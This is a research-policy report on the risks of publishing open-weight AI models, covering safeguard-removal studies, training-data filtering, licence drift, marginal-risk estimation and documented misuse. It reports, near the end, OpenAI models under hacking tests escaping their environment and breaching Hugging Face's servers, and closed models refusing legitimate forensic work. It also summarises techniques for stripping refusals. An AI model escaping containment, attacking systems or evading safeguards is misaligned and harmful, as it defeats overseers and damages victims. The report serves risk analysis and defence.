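If a safeguard only blocks the use of knowledge stored in a model, the harm from removing the safeguard depends on how much knowledge the model contains. FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling, measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared intact models with copies whose safeguards they had removed, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

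The combined score is the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with, multiplied by its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark. On biology, the intact Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while copies with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55 percent to about 85 percent. At 95 percent compliance, the combined score would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, while most of the intact models scored below 0.05.

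A tester who looked only at intact models would therefore have seen little difference between a model that fits on a laptop and one that needs eight expensive chips. The larger models had more knowledge but were also better at refusing, and the two effects roughly cancelled out until the safeguards were removed and only the extra knowledge remained.

An attacker who removes a model's safeguards may also make its answers to harmless questions worse, depending on the method. One method lowered the quality of these answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another had almost no effect.

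The study covers only two families of models, both from 2024 and both with ordinary refusal training. Its measure is also indirect, because it combines willingness to answer harmful questions with accuracy on mostly harmless ones. If models are less accurate on the harmful questions, the measure exaggerates the danger. The finding about compliance doesn't depend on accuracy, and it matters more to a developer deciding which version of a model to test.

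### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Thinking Machines suggested that a developer could remove certain documents before training, so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier, is the most thorough public test of this idea. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had removed.

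#### What they removed

To avoid handling real weapons information, the team worked with related but harmless biology, including research on how viruses become more infectious. It used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such topics. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 percent of the total. The rest could go to a small classifier, a model trained on expert-labelled examples, which separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology.

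The strictest version discarded every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed a little over 8 percent of the main training data. A milder version filtered the main phase the same way but used the classifier in a short final phase, where it removed about 5 percent of the documents. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model, so the extra computing is a weak reason to skip this step.

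Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team noticed that anyone could score 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions by choosing the longest answer. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version of the test in which the model did not see the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

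#### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with the best available safeguards added after training.

The main rival was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing goes astray when it meets harmful material. The two methods have different strengths:

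| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts containing similar questions with their answers | Some protection | Better protection |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Resisted about 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
| Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles | No effect on the safeguard | Safeguard quickly stopped working |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
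| Hostile fine-tuning together with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter most in practice, because thousands of people adapt open-weight models for ordinary purposes. None of them would restore the missing knowledge by accident. Using both methods on one model protected it better overall than either alone, but failed against the combined attack in the last row.

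The 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since the documents and tests behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should require rarer expertise. That is a real obstacle for a lone criminal, but probably not for a state. It also lasts only until somebody who has assembled such data shares it or publishes a model trained on it.

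#### What it cost

The team tested common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, and found no loss of ability in these areas unrelated to the filter. Models also kept most of their high-school and college biology. But the team left virology and medical genomics out of these checks because they overlapped too much with what it was trying to remove. The filtered model would presumably be less useful to a virologist, which counts as success in the tests. The researchers also warn that discarding so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

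#### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering failed most clearly when the researchers gave a model the information it lacked. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. Filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

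O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem, arguing that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could find and read it too, so the model adds little. This argument works for a single fact in a single paper, but it is less convincing for a frontier model that can read hundreds of papers, notice which details matter and help to plan the work, because few people could do that alone. The models in the experiment were too weak to test that case.

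The team also tried to misinform the models by mixing false biology into the training data. This did not reliably improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Some groups removed toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive, or to go along with harmful requests, can emerge without any particular document. If they are right, developers can use filtering to remove some knowledge of pathogens, but not a willingness to help criminals.

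### Newer methods and frontier scale

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested filtering on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. According to the summary of their work in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models. Refusals show the opposite trend, because the capability they conceal increases as models grow.

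In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, regularly interrupting the training with adjustments that made the models worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text from PubMed, a database of research papers, an attacker would need to bring a model up to the level of an unfiltered one. A model with 1 billion weights needed more than 20 times as much as a model trained on filtered text without the adjustments. The damage to other knowledge shrank as the models grew. If attackers are short of good data, a twentyfold increase is a serious obstacle, though the experiment used ordinary medical knowledge and a model far too small to be dangerous.

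Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from the training data for the version they published. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. They had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unknown how much protection the filtering still gave.

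#### Removable abilities

Filtering pretraining data withholds the removed knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. If the dangerous ability were confined to a removable part of the model, the developer could publish the weights without that part and keep the complete version for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a technique of this kind that produces both versions from one training run.

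Rathi and Radford describe a simpler way to get two models, in which a developer trains on filtered data and later teaches a private copy the missing material. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but quite expensive for an attacker. They had closed models in mind, but the idea would also suit staged release, since a company could publish the filtered weights and offer the full model to approved laboratories through a monitored service. The gap in cost depends on the developer having data that the attacker lacks, because an attacker with the same data could do the same training.

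#### Nothing comparable at the frontier

No public result appears to demonstrate a tamper-resistant safeguard, a removable ability or durable data filtering in a frontier open-weight model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. By August 2025 several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. Companies may therefore have useful unpublished evidence. Tse and colleagues mention research into safety limits that developers could verify mathematically, but nobody has yet demonstrated such limits at frontier scale.

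It is hard to predict how the results of the small experiments would carry over to larger models. The trends up to 1.8 billion weights are encouraging, but larger models make better use of information in a prompt, and that was the weak point of filtering even at 6.9 billion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose lead author, Stephen Casper, also co-led the filtering experiments, sorts the available safeguards by stage and discusses unsolved problems at each: data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. A developer could test filtering at a larger scale by training two models, identical except for filtering, and letting outsiders attack both, but that would mean paying twice for one of the most expensive parts of development.

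### Whether licence terms reach modified copies

Developers can also attach conditions to a model through its licence, for example by forbidding its use for surveillance or malware. A licence can't physically stop anybody, but it might guide the companies that host a model or build on it. That only works if the terms carry over to modified versions of the model and to any versions derived from those.

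In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 Hugging Face model pages collected in October 2025. They identified more than a million links between models and their derivatives. In this network, they found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of modification.

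Visible evidence of the restrictions faded quickly, with a half-life of 1.31 rounds. After one round, the public record for 38 percent of descendants was clear enough for an outsider to judge which terms applied. That share rose above half in some of the next few rounds, then fell to 26 percent after six rounds and 9 percent after seven.

Licence terms usually went missing because nobody had copied them. When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights inherit its abilities automatically, but the licence terms appear on the new model's page only if that person copies them there. Ordinary software preserves licence terms better. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main library of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in a standard form. Licence terms there became less restrictive over the first two links in the dependency chain and then roughly levelled off.

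Hugging Face could improve matters, but how much would depend heavily on the rule it chose. In simulations, requiring every derivative to inherit its parent's terms did not extend the seven-round limit when the site enforced the rule on fewer than half of the pages with missing information. Many models on those pages have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. A rule requiring every model to declare a licence, and treating models of unclear origin as restricted, raised the limit to about 20 rounds on average at 75 percent enforcement.

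The study measures public records, so it doesn't show that anyone broke a licence or that the original terms lost their legal force. It also covers only one site at one time. But *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reached similar conclusions with different methods. Among 908,449 connected models, it flagged about half for missing or unknown licence information. In 13 percent of cases, a derivative had dropped restrictive terms that it should have kept. For instance, some publishers labelled copies of Llama 3 as Apache 2.0, which they had no right to do.

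Many developers don't restrict how their models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found standard permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, on 61 percent of 500 leading models, and custom licences with rules on acceptable use on about 18 percent. The Japanese project behind *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) chose Apache 2.0, arguing that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence while responsible users bear the burden. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that licences requiring ethical use can give developers a "false sense of security" because courts have not rigorously tested them.

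The argument from LLM-jp is right about criminals, but the loss of licence terms matters more for conditions aimed at businesses. For example, Moonshot wants large hosts of K3 to sign an agreement, but a cloud company that offers a copy of a copy may not know that the condition applies. A developer that required users to keep the safeguards in place as a condition of release would have the same problem, and would seldom find out when users removed them.

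### What a passed test shows about the published model

A safety test on the intact model shows how it will respond to people who use it unmodified. This is useful because many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove its safeguards. But the test shows almost nothing about how the model will respond to people who do remove them, as the gap between 5 and 95 percent compliance in the Llama models shows.

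A developer learns much more by testing a copy of the model that it has deliberately made dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If that copy still fails at the dangerous task when given relevant papers and a search tool, the model probably lacks the ability, and it no longer matters whether the refusals survive. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues treat their results as only a minimum estimate of what a better attacker could recover.

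Qi and colleagues suggest a comparison with safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools, not that it is impossible to open. A developer could similarly report how much hostile training its model withstood, on what data and with which tools. Outsiders could then judge whether a likely attacker has more resources than the test used.

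Published weights stay the same while attack methods, data and search tools improve. A test of a model's safeguards can therefore be accurate on the day of release and misleading two years later, so a sensible developer would want the model to pass by a wide margin.

Refusals should carry no weight in deciding whether to publish a frontier model, including whether to move it from the yellow zone to the green. Filtered training data should carry some weight in biology, if outsiders have attacked the finished model and failed. There is no comparable evidence yet that filtering would protect against hacking, the area where open-weight models have come closest to the frontier.

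A safety test result applies only to the weights tested. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model should repeat the relevant safety tests on its own version, even if the original passed.

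## How much risk one more open release adds

If attackers can strip out a model's refusals, a developer has to estimate the marginal risk of releasing it without them. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for this in 2024, adapted from threat analysis in computer security.

### The six steps

Under their procedure, anyone assessing a release should:

1. name the threat, including how somebody would use a model to cause the harm and what resources that person has;
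2. estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open-weight models;
3. list the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as criminal penalties);
4. look for evidence that open-weight models would add to the harm or get past those defences;
5. consider how easily people could build new defences or adapt old ones;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

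Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they did not judge the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two examples. They judged that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because one person can fine-tune such a model on photographs of a particular victim and share it with others who have no technical skill. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used similar tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

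They also said that the second judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption looks safe now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into exploits before users receive them, for roughly $1,000 each by Epoch AI's estimate. Anyone repeating the 2024 analysis would need a new answer at the fourth step.

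The argument that dangerous biological information is all on the internet anyway is also weaker than it was two years ago. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people little more help with planning a biological attack than the internet did. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. However, the models Zhang names from the trial were closed, and answering questions is much easier than growing a pathogen.

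Kapoor and colleagues warned that the procedure does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at breaking into the networks of small firms. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Criminal gangs that rent computing power attempt 10,000 break-ins a year in one country. Existing defences stop 90 percent of them, so 1,000 succeed. The developer estimates that its model would let the gangs make 10 percent more attempts and would raise their success rate from 10 to 11 percent. That would give 11,000 × 0.11 = 1,210 successful break-ins, 210 more than before. Firms could also use the model to find and fix their own security flaws, which the developer expects would prevent 110 of the extra break-ins, so the release would add 100 a year, an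 increase of 10 percent.

Small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. If attempts rose by 20 percent and the success rate reached 12 percent, there would be 1,440 break-ins before any new defences. Small firms rarely employ security staff, so they might prevent only 40 of these, leaving 400 more than before the release. If attempts rose by only 5 percent and the success rate by half a percentage point, there would be about 100 extra break-ins, and new defences might prevent all of them. The developer's estimate is therefore somewhere between zero and 400 extra break-ins. Most of that range comes from guesses about how gangs and firms will behave, which no test of the model can settle.

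The answer also depends on what the gangs could use instead. If the only equally good model is a closed service, the developer has to estimate how often the gangs could get past its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned against assuming that such safeguards are reliable.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it would raise the current number of break-ins by no more than 10 percent. The first release raises the number from 1,000 to 1,100. The second developer starts from 1,100, so its model can raise the total to 1,210. After six such releases the total is 1,772, an increase of 77 percent, even though every developer followed the rule.

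Bengio and colleagues raised this concern about open releases in general, and the OpenAI researchers who studied gpt-oss gave a similar warning about their own results. Something similar happened with hacking ability in the summer of 2026. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench was about 24 percent in June. Kimi K3 raised it by 8 points to 32 in July, and GLM-5.3 raised it by another 22 to 54 in August, by Zhipu's own measurement, for a total increase of 30 points. Someone who used the best closed models as the baseline could say that neither release added anything, because the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. These scores don't measure actual break-ins, but the choice of baseline would affect an estimate of added break-ins in the same way.

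One remedy is to compare every release with the level of risk on a fixed date and limit the total increase. With a limit of 25 percent, the first two hypothetical models would pass and the third, which would take break-ins to 1,331, would fail. The third developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the others and had only arrived later. A shared allowance would also encourage developers to publish early, before their rivals used it up.

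A developer could instead set an absolute limit on its model's capabilities, regardless of what others have published. But once a rival has released a model that exceeds that limit, a developer deciding alone has a good reason to measure added risk against the latest open models. A regulator that can bind many developers has much less reason to do so, because it can influence the total risk from all their releases.

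### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is the fullest public account of how a developer estimated marginal risk before publishing a model. The researchers studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI published in August 2025. They assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

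The researchers studied biology and hacking. They did not study whether gpt-oss could speed up AI research, which OpenAI also tracks, because the model was far below the level that would concern the company and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

#### Making the model more dangerous

The researchers first trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. The model kept its general scientific ability.

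For biology, they then trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or decode a file to recover hidden text.

They compared the result with the closed model o3 and, in biology, also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3.

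| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on a test of practical knowledge, worse on the company's other tests | Worse on every test |
| Open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin; clearly ahead on one test | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at written questions about biological threats, worse at correcting laboratory protocols | No measured baseline |

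TroubleshootingBench was the test on which gpt-oss clearly led the other open-weight models. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols, not available online, from their own laboratory work, introduced mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. Such questions come closer to testing the skills that written instructions leave out. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below 36.4 percent, the score needed to reach the top fifth of human experts.

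SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access. In a wider assessment, which included experts questioning the model by hand, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints from the researchers. They estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably attract attention. Most failures came from managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. That should have worried anyone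 planning for 2026, because developers were working hard to fix those general weaknesses. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

#### The baseline moved during the study

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Partway through the comparison, Moonshot published Kimi K2 and Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI found that both performed well enough that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance over other open-weight models in dangerous biology. OpenAI was right to include the new models, since attackers could use them, but including them made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify without making gpt-oss any safer.

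The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers wrote that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

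#### Outside review and limits

SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and tried stronger software for directing the model. The reviewers improved the study, but OpenAI decided which advice to take and whether to publish the weights.

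Some of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was relative to its rivals. The researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. Others make it look less dangerous than it was. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

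OpenAI looked for an effect of roughly halving the amount of data in several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss. The model showed no obvious deficit in biology compared with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. A developer hoping to protect a large model by filtering would therefore probably have to remove much more data.

#### Comparable studies from 2026

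The study compares only models from 2025, so it provides little evidence about the risk of publishing a frontier model now. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, o3 about 147, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, about 152. OpenAI could reassure readers by showing that its model was weaker than o3, but a developer of a leading open-weight model can no longer do that.

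No equally detailed study of a 2026 open-weight model appears to be public. Thinking Machines came closest when it also trained Inkling to comply with harmful requests, but it published no scores. CAISI, a government testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. It later assessed GLM-5.3, and it tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. Such rankings help with the fourth of the six steps, but somebody still has to estimate how much more harm a higher-ranked model would cause.

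### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Published estimates for 2026 range from about four to seven months and depend heavily on which ability is measured and how.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best available each day from January to May | 4 months on average |
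| AISI, July | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months, and more than 7 |
| CAISI, September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general index combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the index many times on random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and when the researchers instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher,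 the average lag grew to six months.

The average score gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so "four months behind" may understate the difference in ability. Epoch AI also says its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

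*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability directly. AISI gave models up to five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to others that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also contain no active defenders.

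AISI warns against extending its result to abilities other than hacking, and the trends support this warning. AISI measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for most of 2025, which has since shrunk, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. An open-weight model could be four months behind in hacking and much further behind in biology. (An earlier estimate of four to eight months, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relied on outside data.) AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

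CAISI and Epoch AI assessed GLM-5.3 in the same field about a month apart, and their estimates differ by two or three months. This gap suggests that such estimates are imprecise.

### Why a short lag helps both sides

Supporters of open release can argue that if open-weight models are only four months behind closed ones, one company withholding its weights will delay attackers by a few months at most, because another developer will soon publish something similar. Attackers who can jailbreak closed models may not have to wait at all.

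Opponents of open release can cite the same four-month lag. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same ability becomes available without safeguards, and four months gives them little time.

The supporters' argument holds only if a rival will actually publish. If only two or three developers can reach a given level and one holds back, the next release may come much later than the average lag suggests. The added risk also depends on whether criminals can use the closed model. Anthropic strictly limited access to Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model as good at hacking would give most criminals an entirely new capability, even if it arrived only five months later. An open release adds much less risk when anyone can buy access to the closed model and a patient user can get past its safeguards.

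The opponents' argument depends on defenders using the four months before open-weight models match today's closed ones. That may be enough time for a browser maker to fix its code but too little for a hospital to replace old equipment. The danger can grow even if the lag stays constant, because when closed models improve faster, the open-weight models that follow them do too.

### Who could use the added ability

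A new model helps only the people who can run it. Kimi K3 needs about twenty expensive chips just to load. OpenAI says its larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The largest models are too big for most individuals to run privately, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

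Most attackers do not need their own hardware, since they can pay a hosting company to run the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These prices would not deter a criminal who expected to steal thousands of dollars.

Some hosts may also offer versions of a model with its refusals removed. OpenAI's researchers noted that others had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The hardware barrier is therefore most useful when hosts check which models they serve and who their customers are.

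States with large hacking agencies probably gain least from a new open-weight model, since they have other tools and can pay for experts. Complete beginners may gain less than their test scores with a model would imply, because they still have to choose a target, avoid detection and turn stolen access into money. The largest increase in cybercrime may come from competent groups with modest budgets, which could use a good model in place of specialists they cannot afford to hire. Beginners are a greater concern in biology than in cybercrime, because a single success could kill many people.

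Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found that Magic, an AI start-up, described one possible attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions. Without a description of the attacker, a result like OpenAI's 367 attempts is hard to interpret, because needing that many attempts would stop an impatient attacker but not a patient one with money.

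### Documented misuse

The public record from 2025 and 2026 includes cases of people misusing open-weight language models, but it does not show how common such misuse is.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It requested commands from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, hosted on Hugging Face, and ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers did not need their own AI hardware. They may not have needed the model much, since experienced hackers can write such commands themselves.

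A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its malicious code. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built as a demonstration. But it appeared within weeks of the model's release, and OpenAI had not retrained the smaller model in its worst-case study.

The breaches at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 are more serious, but public reports do not establish which steps the attacker needed the DeepSeek model to complete.

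Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, but much of it came from AI companies' own security analyses. Developers cannot analyse the private use of downloaded weights, so counting published cases overstates the misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

Investigators detected LameHug's use of Qwen because the malware contained its instructions to the model and contacted an outside host. If the attackers had run the model privately and sent only the finished commands, a victim would have seen an ordinary attack. Fake sexual images are easier to trace to open models because the images circulate, while a phishing email or code may carry no sign of who or what wrote it.

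Failed attempts are even harder to count. Nobody knows how many people have asked a downloaded model for help with a weapon and got a useless answer, or how many gave up because their hardware was too weak. Without those numbers, researchers cannot calculate how often misuse succeeds or whether a given release raised the rate. Hosts could provide some of this data by publishing figures on the abuse they detect, and incident investigators could record which model an attacker used when they can identify it. Private use would still go uncounted, so a lack of reported harm after one release is poor evidence that the next will be safe.

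## Whether defenders gain from open weights and from delay

An estimate of a release's marginal risk has to subtract the benefit to defenders. The signatories of the industry letter expect open weights to strengthen defence, which is a reason to publish early, but developers that stage a release delay publication because they expect defenders to use the time. The best evidence for the first claim comes from one company's investigation of a break-in, and the best on the second comes from lists of unfixed software flaws.

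### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and its security team then had to work out what the intruder had done.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading closed models through their paid APIs. The work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents built on the model read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face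 says this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

Nvidia, which supports open weights, wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack "and contain the intrusion", but Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis. The estimate of time saved comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Still, the company had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating, and it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

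A ban on Chinese models would have denied an American company this tool while American models were attacking it, an irony Sherman (2026) returns to throughout *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The case is weaker evidence against delay. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 only a month earlier, but CAISI rated its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Hugging Face therefore managed with a model about five months behind the frontier. Reading a log is also easier than writing an exploit, so an even older model might have been enough, though Hugging Face does not report trying one.

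The company also had the hardware to run GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and needs about ten H100 chips at one byte per weight. noze mentions a program that runs the model in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk as needed, but this is slow, and speed was the main benefit in July. A small firm could rent the chips, but it would then have to send its log to machines outside the firm.

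### Whether trusted access would have served as well

OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted users do security work that their ordinary safeguards would block. OpenAI says its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, should reduce friction for defenders while still preventing data theft, malware and destructive testing. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the breach (OpenAI, 2026).

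If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, the refusals would probably not have been a problem, since studying an attacker's commands is ordinary defensive work. But a company has to enrol before it needs the help. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, valued being able to work "without asking anyone's permission".

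Trusted access is worse for confidentiality, because a hosted model's provider receives whatever the customer sends. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator, users in the top tier of OpenAI's programme cannot choose to have OpenAI retain none of their data. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it, so using a hosted model might have meant sending the evidence to the company responsible. A hosted model can also become unavailable at short notice, as Fable did for nearly three weeks in June.

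Trusted access would therefore have been about as good for reading the log and worse for keeping it secret. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. That is good advice for a company with enough chips to run one, but for a dentist's office or a small town council, it is probably more realistic to rely on a security contractor who already has permission to use a closed model.

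### Flaws that outsiders have found

Public weights also let researchers study why safeguards fail. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discoveries that attackers can get around refusals with computer-optimised strings of text, that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity disables refusals, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

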